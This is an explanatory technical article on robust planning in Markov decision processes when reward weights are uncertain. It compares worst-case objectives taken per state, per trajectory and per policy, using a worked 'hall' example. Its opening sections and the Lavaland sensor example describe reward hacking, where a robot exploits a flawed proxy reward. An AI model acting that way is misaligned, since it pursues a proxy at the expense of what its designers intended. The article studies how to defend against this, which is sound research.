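# Planning for the worst case over whole trajectories when reward weights are uncertain

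## The problem: planning when the reward weights are uncertain

A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a sequence of choices in a partly random environment. Researchers use it to plan, for example, a robot's route across a building or a patient's course of treatment. In the standard model, the agent knows how the environment responds to each action and how much reward each outcome earns. Planning then means finding the behaviour with the highest expected total reward.

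An agent's knowledge of the reward is often incomplete. It may know which properties of the world matter, such as the length of a journey or the ground a robot drives over, but not how much each one affects the reward, or even whether it raises or lowers it. One cautious response is to pick the behaviour with the highest worst-case total reward across the weightings that the evidence still allows.

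The problem predates current AI systems, but work on it continues because of them. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, assume that human preferences are too complex to codify, so designers give an agent a proxy, a reward function that only approximates what they want. An agent that optimises the proxy hard enough may find behaviour that scores well on it but that the designer would consider bad, which researchers call reward hacking. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, address this with a worst-case method that trains a policy to do well under the least favourable of all the rewards that correlate with the proxy to a given degree.

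### Trajectories and policies

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines a finite Markov decision process as having a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward function r, a probability distribution over starting states, and transition probabilities P(s, a, s′), the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. The process starts in a random state, the agent takes an action, the process moves to a random next state, and so on. The resulting sequence of states and actions is a trajectory, written ξ.

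There are two usual ways to add up the rewards along a trajectory. With a finite horizon, the process stops after a fixed number of steps and the total is a plain sum. With a discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, the process runs forever and a reward received at step t is multiplied by γ^t. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 10. The choice matters little, because a modeller can turn a finite-horizon problem into a discounted one by making a separate copy of each state for each time step and rescaling the rewards.

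A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Policies differ in how much they may take into account:

- A history-dependent policy sets action probabilities from the whole record of states and actions so far.
- A Markovian policy uses only the current state and the time step.
- A stationary policy uses only the current state.
- A deterministic stationary policy always takes the same action in a given state.

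Each class contains the next. Mixed policies work differently. *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) defines a mixed policy as one where the agent draws one of several stationary policies at random at the start and follows only that policy from then on. If a robot passes the same fork many times, it flips a coin at every visit under a stationary policy with even odds, whereas under a mixed policy it flips once before setting out and turns the same way every time.

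When the agent knows the reward, these distinctions hardly matter. Grand-Clément calls it the "fundamental theorem of MDPs" that some deterministic stationary policy does at least as well as every other policy, however long its memory. The reason is that the route by which the agent reached a state changes neither the transition probabilities ahead of it nor the rewards still to come. Planning therefore breaks up into one equation per state, the Bellman equation:

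v(s) = max over a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ·v(s′) ], summing over the next states s′.

Here v(s) is the highest expected total reward obtainable from s onwards. Standard algorithms solve these equations quickly because the total reward is a sum of contributions from single steps.

### Features and weights

Suppose each state s has a vector of features φ(s), such as one indicator for grass, one for dirt and one for the target. Adding these up along a trajectory, with discounting where it applies, gives the trajectory's feature counts φ(ξ). A linear reward multiplies each count by a weight and adds the results:

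reward of ξ = w·φ(ξ).

If the weights are +10 for the target, −1 for dirt and −3 for grass, a trajectory that crosses five dirt cells and one grass cell and then reaches the target earns 10 − 5 − 3 = 2. A policy also has feature counts, which are the average of φ(ξ) over the trajectories it produces. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, write these expected counts for a policy π as μ(π) and note that the value of π is w·μ(π).

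Syed, Bowling and Schapire justify treating the features as known and the weights as unknown with an example from earlier work, driving a car. A driver's behaviour plausibly maximises some reward that depends on a few things (her speed, the positions of other cars, the terrain). Anyone can list these, but hardly anyone could specify how much weight each should get relative to the others. The assumption depends heavily on the choice of features, though. If a designer encoded terrain by the red, green and blue values of its colour, probably no weight vector would express a sensible preference between grass and lava.

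### The designer's reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the account of weight uncertainty that matters most for worst-case planning. In its example, an engineer named Alice builds a mobile robot called Rob. She expects Rob to encounter dirt paths and lawns, so she writes a reward that sends it to a target quickly and keeps it off the grass where possible. She tests the reward in a training environment, and it works. Once deployed, Rob encounters lava. Alice's reward contains no penalty for lava because she didn't think of it, so a robot that takes the reward literally drives straight through.

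Their proposal is that Rob should treat the reward Alice wrote as an observation about what she wants, and should read it in the light of the environment she had in mind when she wrote it. To do this, Rob needs a model of how designers come to write rewards. Let w be Alice's true weights, w̃ the proxy weights she wrote down and M̃ the training environment. Then

P(w̃ | w, M̃) ∝ exp( β · w·φ̃ ),

where φ̃ stands for the expected feature counts of a robot that runs on w̃ in M̃. In words: the better the training behaviour that a proxy produces, judged by Alice's true weights, the more likely she is to have written that proxy. The number β measures her skill. At β = 0 she picks a proxy at random, and as β grows she almost always picks one of the best. The robot in her head is a near-optimal planner, which takes trajectories with higher proxy reward exponentially more often.

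Bayes' rule turns the model round:

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp( β · w·φ̃ ) / Z(w).

P(w) is Rob's prior over weights, and Z(w) sums the same exponential over every proxy Alice could have written instead. Dividing by Z(w) favors weights under which the observed proxy does well compared with the alternatives, rather than weights that make every trajectory look good. Z is hard to compute because each term requires solving a planning problem, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it. One of their approximations can be read as Rob acting as if Alice had given it β demonstrations with feature counts φ̃, where β is larger the more Rob trusts her as a designer.

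The training environment contains no lava, so the lava count in φ̃ is zero whichever proxy Alice writes. Rob's candidate weight for lava is multiplied by zero in the numerator and in every term of Z(w), so it drops out. If the prior treats the lava weight as independent of the others, Rob's belief about it doesn't change. Rob does become more certain about the weights on grass and dirt, which affected behaviour in training.

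The same arithmetic applies to a kind of reward hacking. In a second version of the problem, Rob has two sensors that each report grass, dirt or target, and they always agree during training. When two features have equal counts f, together they contribute w₁f + w₂f = (w₁ + w₂)f, so training can determine the sum of the two weights but not how it is split between them. Alice's proxy relies on one sensor. In some cells of the test environment, one sensor reports target and the other reports grass. A robot that takes the proxy literally heads for the cells where the sensor it relies on wrongly reports target. A robot with the posterior has no reason to prefer that sensor.

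Both versions belong to a family of grid worlds that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call Lavaland, with training maps of 70% dirt and 30% grass and test maps in which 5% of the cells are lava. They are fairly easy for Rob because it has a lava feature whose weight it can be unsure about. The harder versions remove that feature, and each terrain type instead produces noisy observations in 50 dimensions. In one of them, Alice obtains her proxy by fitting a linear reward to 1,000 samples of dirt, grass and target. Cautious planning with the posterior again took Rob into lava less often than literal obedience did, though it was less successful when the proxy relied on a classifier's output. The error model is simple, as its inventors say. It treats Alice's mistakes as independent noise, whereas a real designer may be wrong in the same direction every time.

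Weight uncertainty can also arise when an agent learns rewards from people instead of from a written proxy. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) lists demonstrations of a task and a person's preferences between demonstrations as sources from which an agent can infer a distribution over rewards. Neither source removes the uncertainty. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) point out in *Supervised Reward Inference* that many combinations of a reward and a way of planning can explain the same observed behaviour. Uncertainty can also be represented without probabilities. Liu and colleagues use a set of admissible rewards, which they define by correlation with the proxy on the states and actions that a reference policy visits. As in the lava example, the proxy doesn't constrain the reward in situations outside that coverage, so the worst admissible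 reward there can be arbitrarily bad.

### Why expected reward ignores the spread

With a posterior in hand, the obvious plan is to maximise expected reward under it. For linear rewards, and writing w̄ for the mean of the weights,

E[ w·φ(ξ) ] = E[w]·φ(ξ) = w̄·φ(ξ),

so the trajectory with the highest expected reward is the trajectory that is best under the single weight vector w̄.

The same two steps work for a policy, with μ(π) in place of φ(ξ). As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe in their appendix, finding out which weights are uncertain affects the plan only through its effect on the mean.

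For example, suppose the lava weight is equally likely to be −10 or +10, and the dirt weight is −1. A short route to the target crosses three dirt cells and two lava cells, while a detour crosses seven dirt cells. Ignoring the target's reward, which is the same for both routes, the detour is worth −7 for certain. The short route is worth either −23 or +17, which averages −3, so the expected-reward planner takes it. A robot that was certain lava was harmless would do the same. (The average does respond to a posterior that favours one weight. If −10 is three times as likely as +10, the short route averages −13 and the planner takes the detour.) But the average doesn't reflect the gap between −23 and +17. A worst-case planner compares −23 with −7 and takes the detour.

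The argument assumes that the agent learns nothing more about the weights after it starts acting. Grand-Clément gives an example with one state and two actions, where one action gives a reward of 1 at every step, the other gives 0, and the agent does not know which is which. If both possibilities are equally likely, each action has a mean reward of ½, and at γ = 0.9 any policy that never observes its reward has an expected total of 5. An agent that observed its reward could try one action and then always choose the better one, for an expected total of 9.5. The standard definition of a history rules this out because a history records states and actions but not rewards. Likewise, when Rob touches lava in the model, it does not learn what Alice would have thought.

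### The worst case and its price

If the mean discards the spread, the agent needs another summary. Syed and Schapire choose the worst case because the true weights are unknown. But not knowing the weights does not by itself require planning for the worst of them. An agent with a posterior could instead subtract a penalty for variance or average over the worst few per cent of cases. Planning for the worst case does have two practical advantages. It needs only a list of candidate weights, without probabilities, and it gives a simple guarantee that the agent will receive at least the value it computed if the true weights are on the list.

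The main drawback, which *Inverse Reward Design* acknowledges, is that a robot cautious enough to avoid lava also avoids "potentially good things, like a giant pot of gold". Neither gold nor lava appeared in training, so the posterior on gold's weight is just as wide and its worst candidate value may be just as bad. In the example above, Rob would make the same detour if the two unfamiliar cells held treasure. No planner can fix this from the posterior alone, because the posterior contains nothing that distinguishes gold from lava.

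Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, ran into the same difficulty on 12-by-12 grids and called it "blindness to success". While the reward was still uncertain, his cautious agents preferred to stay near their starting cell and earned much less than they could have. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues anticipate asking the designer follow-up questions as a remedy. Liampas tried a version of this in which the agent repeatedly asks which of several reward functions works best in a given environment. The shortfall shrank abruptly at about the point where the posterior settled on the intended reward. However, the answers came from a program that knew the true reward, and people would answer less reliably. Until the answers arrive, the agent has to act on a wide posterior, and how much reward it gives up depends on how it applies the worst case.

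"Worst case" is ambiguous. The appendix of *Inverse Reward Design* offers two readings, one with a single worst weight vector for the whole trajectory and one with a separate worst weight vector for each state. A planner could also choose the worst weights for a policy's expected feature counts. *Inverse Reward Design* notes that the trajectory-wide version makes the planning problem no longer equivalent to a Markov decision process. The Bellman equation may therefore not solve it. The problem is to decide whether the agent should take the worst case over states, trajectories or policies, and how it can solve the resulting planning problem.

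## Taking the worst case per state, per trajectory or per policy

A small example is enough to separate the three readings. An agent stands in a hall with doors to three rooms. It enters a room, collects what it finds there and returns to the hall, and it has time for two visits. The rooms hold two materials, and the features count how many kilograms of each the agent collects:

- Room L gives (1, 0), a kilogram of the first material.
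- Room R gives (0, 1), a kilogram of the second.
- Room S gives (0.4, 0.4), a smaller amount of both.

The agent's owner needs only one of the materials, and the agent doesn't know which, so the candidate weights are w1 = (1, 0) and w2 = (0, 1). There is no discounting, and the rooms refill between visits, so the agent can enter the same room twice. The agent resembles the robot with two sensors in *Inverse Reward Design*, which knew the sum of two weights but not how to split it.

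### Three objectives

Suppose a policy π produces a trajectory ξ through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and let w1 to wK be the candidate weights. The three objectives are

A(π) = E[ Σ γ^t · min over k of wk·φ(s_t) ], summing over the steps t,

B(π) = E[ min over k of wk·φ(ξ) ],

C(π) = min over k of E[ wk·φ(ξ) ] = min over k of wk·μ(π).

The expectations are over the trajectories that π produces, and γ = 1 in the hall. A uses the per-state minimum. It finds the worst weights for each state visited, adds up the resulting rewards and averages over trajectories. B uses the per-trajectory minimum, adding up the features and then finding the worst weights for each trajectory's total. C uses the per-policy minimum, averaging the totals over trajectories and then finding the worst weights for that average.

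In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) describe the same three positions for any function that turns several kinds of reward into one number. They call the corresponding objectives "returns of scalarised rewards" (A), "expected scalarised returns" (B) and "scalarised expected returns" (C). If the function is linear, the same policies are optimal under all three. A minimum over several weight vectors is not linear, so its position can change which policies are optimal.

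For every policy, A ≤ B ≤ C. To prove the first inequality, fix a trajectory and any candidate wj. At each step the smallest of the rewards wk·φ(s_t) is at most wj·φ(s_t). Multiplying by γ^t and adding up the steps gives

Σ γ^t · min over k of wk·φ(s_t) ≤ wj·φ(ξ).

This holds for every j, including the j that makes the right-hand side smallest, so averaging over trajectories gives A ≤ B. The second inequality follows in the same way, with trajectories in place of steps. On every trajectory, the smallest of the totals wk·φ(ξ) is at most wj·φ(ξ), so B is at most the average of wj·φ(ξ). Since this is true for every j, B ≤ C.

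If the policy always produces the same trajectory, B equals C because there is nothing to average. More generally, B equals C whenever a single weight vector is worst for every trajectory that can occur, and A equals B whenever a single vector is worst at every step.

Sometimes all three agree. Suppose each weight can lie anywhere in its own interval, whatever the other weights are, and no feature is ever negative. The worst case then sets every weight to its lower limit, in every state and on every trajectory. The agent can plan with those weights as if it knew them to be true. The earlier choice between lava and a detour was of this kind, because only the lava weight was uncertain and its worst value was always −10. The objectives come apart when a weight vector that is bad for one outcome is good for another, as in the hall:

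| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| S at both visits | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| L, then R | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A fair coin between L and R at each visit | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| One coin toss, then L twice or R twice | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the third row, the agent enters two different rooms half the time and ends up with a kilogram of each material, worth 1 under either candidate. Otherwise it enters the same room twice and has two kilograms of one material, which is worth 0 if the owner needs the other. The worst-case rewards average 0.5, so B = 0.5. The expected feature counts are (1, 1), so C = 1.

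An agent that maximises A enters S twice and gets a value of 0.8. An agent that maximises B enters L and then R (or R and then L) and gets a value of 1. The best second room therefore depends on the first, which is a problem for any method that plans backwards from the last visit. Under C, the last three policies tie at 1. No policy has a higher C, because each visit adds at most one kilogram in total, so the expected amounts of the two materials can't both exceed 1 after two visits.

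The agent that maximises A can give up much more than 0.2. If S held only 0.01 kg of each material, that agent would still enter S twice and collect 0.02 kg of whatever the owner needs. It would have collected 1 kg by entering L and then R.

### The two equations in the appendix

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write the trajectory-wide version as equation 7 of their paper and the per-state version as equation 8. With {wi} for a set of weight vectors sampled from the posterior, the equations are

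(7) ξ* = argmax over ξ of [ min over w in {wi} of w·φ(ξ) ],

(8) ξ* = argmax over ξ of [ Σ min over w in {wi} of w·φ(s_t) ], summing over the states s_t in ξ.

Both equations pick a single trajectory, so neither contains an expectation. Equation 8 is objective A for a trajectory that is certain. Equation 7 is B and C at once, since the two are equal in that case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call equation 8 "more conservative" because the minimiser can pick a different reward at each time step, which is the inequality A ≤ B for a single trajectory. In the hall, equation 8 picks S twice and equation 7 picks L and R. (In their own tests the per-state version was the more robust of the two. They suspect that this was a side effect of sampling the candidate weights.)

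A robot whose moves always succeed can choose a trajectory directly. If its wheels sometimes slip, it can only choose a policy, and there are then two ways to extend equation 7. Putting the minimum inside the expectation gives B, and putting it outside gives C. The appendix doesn't discuss this choice, but it cites the linear program of Syed, Bowling and Schapire as a way to solve equation 7, and that program maximises C.

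Even when every move succeeds, Equation 7 and maximising C can give different answers if the agent can choose at random. Suppose the agent in the hall has time for only one visit. Under Equation 7 it chooses S, with a value of 0.4, because L and R are each worth 0 in the worst case. An agent that maximises C instead tosses a fair coin to choose between L and R. Its expected feature counts are (0.5, 0.5), worth 0.5 under either candidate, which no single trajectory achieves.

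### When the opponent chooses the weights

We can also understand the objectives by imagining an opponent who knows the agent's policy and picks the weights that are worst for the agent. The three objectives differ in when the opponent picks the weights and what the opponent has seen by then.

Under C, the opponent picks one weight vector before the first step. It knows the policy but can't foresee how any coin will land. McMahan, Gordon and Blum, in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, study this game with a robot that plans a path while an adversary places sensors that affect the cost of each route. They write it as a matrix with a row for each deterministic policy and a column for each cost vector the adversary can choose. For the hall, some of the rows (with rewards in place of costs) are

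| Deterministic policy | Reward under w1 | Reward under w2 |
|---|---|---|
| L twice | 2 | 0 |
| R twice | 0 | 2 |
| L, then R | 1 | 1 |
| S twice | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The single coin toss mixes the first two rows equally, which gives 1 in each column, so the opponent does equally well with either.

Under B, the opponent picks one weight vector for the whole run after it ends. If the coin sent the agent to L twice, the opponent picks w2, and if it sent the agent to R twice, the opponent picks w1. The agent gets 0 either way. Under A, the opponent picks again at every visit, after seeing which room the agent has entered. It picks w2 in L and w1 in R, so the agent gets 0 even if it visits both rooms.

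Whether a coin toss protects the agent therefore depends on whether it comes before or after the choice of weights. Economists have studied the same question for choices under ambiguity, which is uncertainty without known probabilities. *Randomization and ambiguity perception* (Akita and Nakamura, 2025) describes two bets that each pay $100 or nothing. One pays if it is at least 20 °C in Athens, the other if it is at least 20 °C in Beijing. Someone who knows little about either city could toss a coin to choose between them. If she tosses it before the temperatures are settled, she ends up with an ambiguous bet however it lands, so the toss hedges nothing. A toss made after they are settled, but while she still doesn't know them, can hedge because it evens out her expected payoff across the possible temperatures.

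With one visit to the hall, a coin toss between L and R gets 0 under the first order of events, as it does under B, and 0.5 under the second, as it does under C. Ke and Zhang (2020), in *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, model someone who believes that nature makes part of its choice before she moves and the rest afterwards. Randomising may then remove some but not all of the ambiguity.

When an agent's reward is uncertain, C fits the actual order of events better, because the owner already needs one material or the other when the agent sets out, and the coin doesn't change which. But once the coin has landed on L, the agent is in the same position as one that chose L without a toss, and its trip may be worthless. Unlike B, C still scores the agent by the average over both outcomes of the toss.

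Grand-Clément distinguishes between opponents who change the transition probabilities at every step after seeing the current state and action, after seeing only the state, or before seeing either. Applying the third timing to rewards gives an objective different from A, B and C. The opponent remembers earlier visits and picks new weights for each visit, but it has to pick them before the agent enters a room. The plan of L and then R is worth 0 against this opponent, because it knows which room comes next. Tossing a fresh coin at each visit is still worth 1. The single coin toss is worth 0.5, because the opponent can work out the second room after seeing the first.

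### What the per-state minimum adds to the candidate set

The features depend only on the state, so under A the same weights are the worst ones every time the agent enters a given room. The opponent could therefore fix its choice for each room in advance, and the reward doesn't need to change during the run. A does require that the choice for one room place no limit on the choice for another.

In *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023) call a set of possible reward functions rectangular if it can be split into a separate set of possibilities for each state, with every combination allowed. They prove that running the usual worst-case Bellman equation on a non-rectangular set gives the answer for the smallest rectangular set that contains it.

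In the hall, the candidates give rooms L, R and S the rewards (1, 0, 0.4) and (0, 1, 0.4). Allowing every combination adds two more reward functions, (1, 1, 0.4) and (0, 0, 0.4). A is the expected total under (0, 0, 0.4), in which L and R are both worthless. Neither candidate is that function, since the owner certainly needs one of the two materials. An agent that maximises A therefore gives up reward to guard against a case it could have ruled out.

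If two candidate weight vectors disagree about the reward in 20 states, allowing every combination turns two reward functions into 2²⁰, or more than a million. Gadot and colleagues argue that researchers assume rectangular sets only to make the computation manageable. They warn that a self-driving car that plans with such sets may become so cautious that it never gets near its destination.

### Matching the objective to the uncertainty

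Wang, Si and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, argue that when transition probabilities are uncertain, the opponent in a robust planning problem should have about as much freedom as the real environment. If the environment follows fixed but unknown probabilities, the opponent should have to choose once and keep to its choice. If hidden variables make the environment respond to earlier events, the opponent should be able to respond too. An opponent with too little freedom misses variation that the agent will meet in practice, while one with too much forces the agent to prepare for unrealistic cases.

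By this standard, an agent that faces one fixed but unknown reward should use B or C. If the true weights are among the candidates, C is a lower bound on the expected reward, and so are A and B, since they are no higher than C. But A and B can be so low that the agent rejects a good policy, as happens under A with L and then R.

A is the right choice when the rewards of different states can vary independently. Suppose the agent knows that its owner can use both materials, so each visit to S is worth 0.8. But rooms L and R may each have flooded, which would make their contents worthless, and a flood in one room reveals nothing about the other. Both may have flooded, so going to L and then R may earn nothing, and an agent that wants a guarantee should go to S twice.

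Mertens and colleagues give another reason to evaluate each step separately, based on the nature of harm rather than uncertainty about the weights. The injury from a car crash depends on the force of that crash, and a series of light bumps doesn't add up to one severe impact. A designer could therefore reasonably apply a non-linear penalty at each step, but this doesn't justify taking the minimum over weights separately in each state. A driver may be unsure how bad a severe crash is, but the answer is the same at every junction.

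The choice between B and C is harder, and the usual advice is to base it on how often the agent will use the policy. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) recommends the equivalent of C when the same user runs a policy many times and the returns accumulate, and the equivalent of B when there will be few runs or when each run serves a different user. Mertens and colleagues contrast a company that processes many videos every day and cares about its average power use and speed with a patient who will go through a treatment only once.

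The single coin toss in the hall fits this advice. If the owner sends the agent out every morning, half the trips will bring back two kilograms of the right material and half none, for an average of one kilogram per trip. An owner who needs some of the material today would prefer the agent to visit both rooms.

The advice only partly applies to uncertain weights. The patient's preferences are non-linear in the outcome, whereas in the hall the reward is linear under either candidate, and we take the minimum only because the agent doesn't know which candidate is right. The true weights are also the same on every run, but B lets the worst weights differ between trajectories, so its value may not be the expected reward under any candidate. B is therefore justified only if we want each individual run to be acceptable under every candidate, which is a stronger requirement than a good average.

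In a small experiment by Mertens and colleagues, the position of the non-linear function appeared to change who bore the risk. They simulated three workers of different skill sharing three tasks that involved toxic substances, with the tasks reassigned daily for 30 days. Their utility function penalised a worker's total dose for the month once it approached 400 units. When they applied it to each simulated month, as in B, the learned policy rotated the workers and kept all three totals close to 400. When they applied it to the average over many months, as in C, the policy rotated the two most skilled workers to keep them below the limit and let the least skilled worker exceed it.

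Part of the difference between the two policies may come from their learning algorithms, which were not the same. Each run was also repeated with only three random seeds, which makes the comparison less reliable. Another policy was trained for the per-step objective, but with a different utility function based on daily doses, so its results can't show the effect of applying the same function to a single step.

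## Which results about Markov decision processes fail and which survive

With a known reward, an agent can plan backwards from its last decision and needs only a deterministic stationary policy. In the hall, the best second room depended on the first, so planning backwards can't work in its usual form. Much of the theory still holds under C, the per-policy minimum, including the result that the agent needs no memory of its past.

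### What the Bellman recursion assumes

When the reward function is known, the reward collected so far adds the same amount to the total of every continuation, so it can't change which continuation is best. This is why the Bellman equation needs only one number v(s) for each state.

With K candidate weights, the agent has K running totals, c1 to cK, and each continuation has K further totals, f1 to fK. The worst-case total is the minimum over k of ck + fk, and a change in the running totals can change which continuation is best. In the hall, with one visit left, the worst-case totals are

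| Collected so far | L last | R last | S last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| (1, 0), from L | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| (0, 1), from R | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| (0.4, 0.4), from S | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The agent is in the same state in every row, but the best last room is S in the first and fourth rows, R in the second and L in the third. No single number for the state can produce all of these choices. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) points out that any non-linear utility function invalidates the additive returns that the Bellman equation assumes.

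A planner could run the recursion anyway, using the worst-case reward of each room. For the last visit, it would compare 0 for L, 0 for R and 0.4 for S, and choose S. For the first visit, it would compare 0 + 0.4 for L or R with 0.4 + 0.4 for S, and choose S again. It would therefore visit S twice, which is worth 0.8, although visiting L and then R is worth 1.

### The problem that the recursion does solve

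The recursion correctly maximises A, the per-state objective. All the classical results apply to A because it is the expected total of a known reward function that assigns each state its least favourable value.

In general, as Gadot and colleagues prove in their Proposition 1, the recursion gives the answer for the smallest rectangular set that contains the true one. The reason lies in the robust Bellman equation, which for a set U of possible reward functions is

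v(s) = max over π(s) of min over r in U of Σ π(s, a) · [ r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s, a, s′) · v(s′) ],

where π(s) is a choice of action probabilities in state s, the outer sum is over actions and the inner one over next states.

The equation for state s involves only the rewards in s. Let U_s be the collection of rewards that the functions in U give to the actions in s. The smallest rectangular set containing U combines these collections freely across states, so it has the same U_s as U in every state, and the two sets produce identical equations. The equations have only one solution, because each round of updating multiplies the distance between any two guesses by at most γ. Both sets therefore give the same answer, which doesn't depend on how U links the rewards in different states.

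Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, give an example of how much making an uncertainty set rectangular can add to it when transitions are uncertain. Two states share the same unknown probabilities of moving to the next state. If a single number between 0 and 1 describes those probabilities, the possible pairs form the diagonal of a square. The smallest rectangular set containing them is the whole square, including corners where the two states behave in opposite ways. The recursion still converges as usual, so a planner gets no sign that the set includes these extra pairs.

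Grand-Clément proves that, when transition probabilities are uncertain, the robust Bellman equation gives the right value for every reward function, starting distribution and discount factor only if the convex hull of the uncertainty set is rectangular.

The answer can also depend on where the modeller assigns the reward. The hall model treats the rooms as states and gives the reward inside them. Suppose the modeller instead credits the material when the agent opens the door, so that the reward belongs to an action in the hall. This changes nothing when the reward is known, but it matters in the robust equation because the rectangular sets of Gadot and colleagues separate states but not the actions within a state. L and R are now two actions in one state, and the same candidate weights apply to both. A fair coin guarantees 0.5 on the last visit and another 0.5 on the first, so the recursion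 returns 1, the true optimum under C. It finds the optimum only by luck, since it would return 0.8 again if L opened off one hall and R off another, with S available from both. Grand-Clément likewise warns that modellers can't in general simplify the rewards of a robust problem in ways that are harmless in an ordinary one.

### Re-planning on the way

Instead of planning backwards, the agent could solve the whole problem, take the first step of the solution, and then solve what remains. In an ordinary Markov decision process this is safe, because an optimal policy is also optimal from every state it can reach. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, describe this idea as almost axiomatic in the field.

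In the hall, the agent plans L and then R, and enters L. If it then plans the last visit from scratch, R is worth 0 in the worst case and S is worth 0.4, so it enters S. It ends with (1.4, 0.4), a worst case of 0.4. If it may randomise, it tosses a coin between L and R, and its expected amounts are (1.5, 0.5), a worst case of 0.5. Both results are worse than the 1 it had planned for and the 0.8 that the overcautious agent gets by entering S twice.

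The obvious remedy is for the agent to count what it has already collected, so that it sees that R completes the pair. Treating the accumulated features as part of the state does this systematically. Under C, however, remembering what was collected isn't always enough. Suppose that at the start chance decides, with equal odds, whether the agent lands in L and the trip ends there, or reaches the hall with nothing and has one visit. Seen from the start, the best plan for the hall is R, which gives expected amounts of (0.5, 0.5) and is worth 0.5 in the worst case. But an agent that re-plans on reaching the hall finds that R guarantees nothing, so it tosses a coin instead. Seen from the start, that behaviour is worth only 0.25 in the worst case. Memory doesn't help here because the agent has collected nothing, and the best plan depends on what would have happened on the other branch.

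Chong and colleagues analyse an example of the same kind, which Haviv published in 1996. The process must spend no more than 12.5% of its time, on average, in bad states. It first moves, with equal probability, to a part of the system where it spends 20% of its time in bad states or to a state y, where the agent chooses between two actions. Action b pays $20 a step and leads to 10% of the time in bad states, while action a pays $10 a step and leads to less. From y onward, b is within the limit and pays twice as much as a, but it breaks the limit for the process as a whole, because the average of 20% and 10% is 15%.

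Chong and colleagues resolve the conflict by adjusting the limit at y to 5%, since the possible trip to the other branch has used up part of the allowance. Under that limit, a is optimal from both standpoints. They doubt this would satisfy Haviv, because an agent in y knows it will never enter the other branch. They quote Shapiro's requirement that optimal decisions shouldn't depend on scenarios already known to be impossible.

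The same objection applies to entering R in the hall variant. The argument for keeping to the plan relies on the average over many trips, where trips ending in R balance those ending in L. An owner who cares about each trip separately would use B, under which the agent enters S whether it decides at the start or in the hall.

Work on other multistage problems traces the conflict to the same source. In *Time (in)consistency of multistage distributionally robust inventory models with moment constraints* (2013), a planner manages stock without knowing the distribution of demand. The worst-case cost can be strictly higher when the least favourable distribution for the second period may depend on demand in the first than when it cannot. For uncertain utility functions, *Multistage Utility Preference Robust Optimization* (2021) links consistency between early and later plans to a rectangular set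 of utilities. A designer can therefore either enlarge the candidate set until re-planning is safe and accept the extra caution, or keep the true set and have the agent commit to its first plan.

### Why a stationary policy is still enough

Under C, the agent doesn't need a history-dependent policy, even though the best continuation can depend on the past. Grand-Clément's Proposition 4.1 states that for any compact set of reward functions, such as a finite list, some stationary policy has as high a worst-case value as any policy with memory.

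The proof uses the occupancy measure, the expected discounted number of times that a policy visits state s and takes action a there:

x(s, a) = Σ γ^t · Pr(s_t = s and a_t = a), summing over the steps t.

The value of the policy under a reward function r is Σ x(s, a)·r(s, a), summing over states and actions, so two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same value under every r. For any policy, however long its memory, there is a stationary policy with the same occupancy measure. In each state it takes action a with probability

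π(s, a) = x(s, a) / Σ x(s, b), summing over all actions b.

The stationary copy can do anything in states that the original policy never visits. It earns the same as the original under each candidate reward, so it has the same worst case. This holds however the candidates link the rewards in different states, so the set of candidates need not be rectangular.

The agent that tosses one coin and then enters L twice or R twice is equally likely to enter either room on each visit, so its stationary copy tosses a fresh coin every time. The copy's second room no longer depends on its first, but both policies score 1 under C because C depends only on averages. The proposition fails for B, which depends on how the two visits are related. If chance picks L or R for the first visit, an agent with a memory can enter the other room next and score 1 under B, while an agent without one can score at most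 0.5.

The copying argument also fails when the transition probabilities are uncertain, because the occupancy measure then varies with the candidate. Grand-Clément gives an example in which one of two actions always leads to a good state and the other to a bad one, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The agent faces this choice at every second step and earns 1 each time it passes through the good state. At γ = 0.9, the best stationary policy chooses at random every time and guarantees an expected return of about 2.4. An agent with a memory chooses at random once, sees which state it reaches, and chooses correctly from then on, which guarantees about 4.3.

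### Coins and starting states

A stationary policy suffices under C, but the agent may have to randomise. Grand-Clément's Example 4.1 is the earlier problem with one state and two actions, only one of which gives a reward. If the agent takes the first action with probability p, its worst-case total is min(p, 1 − p)/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, tossing a fair coin at every step guarantees 5, while always taking the same action guarantees 0. If the policy can depend on the time step, the agent can do nearly as well without randomising, since alternating between the actions guarantees about 4.7. This may be useful in practice because, as Grand-Clément notes, it is hard to explain to practitioners why they should choose a patient's treatment at random.

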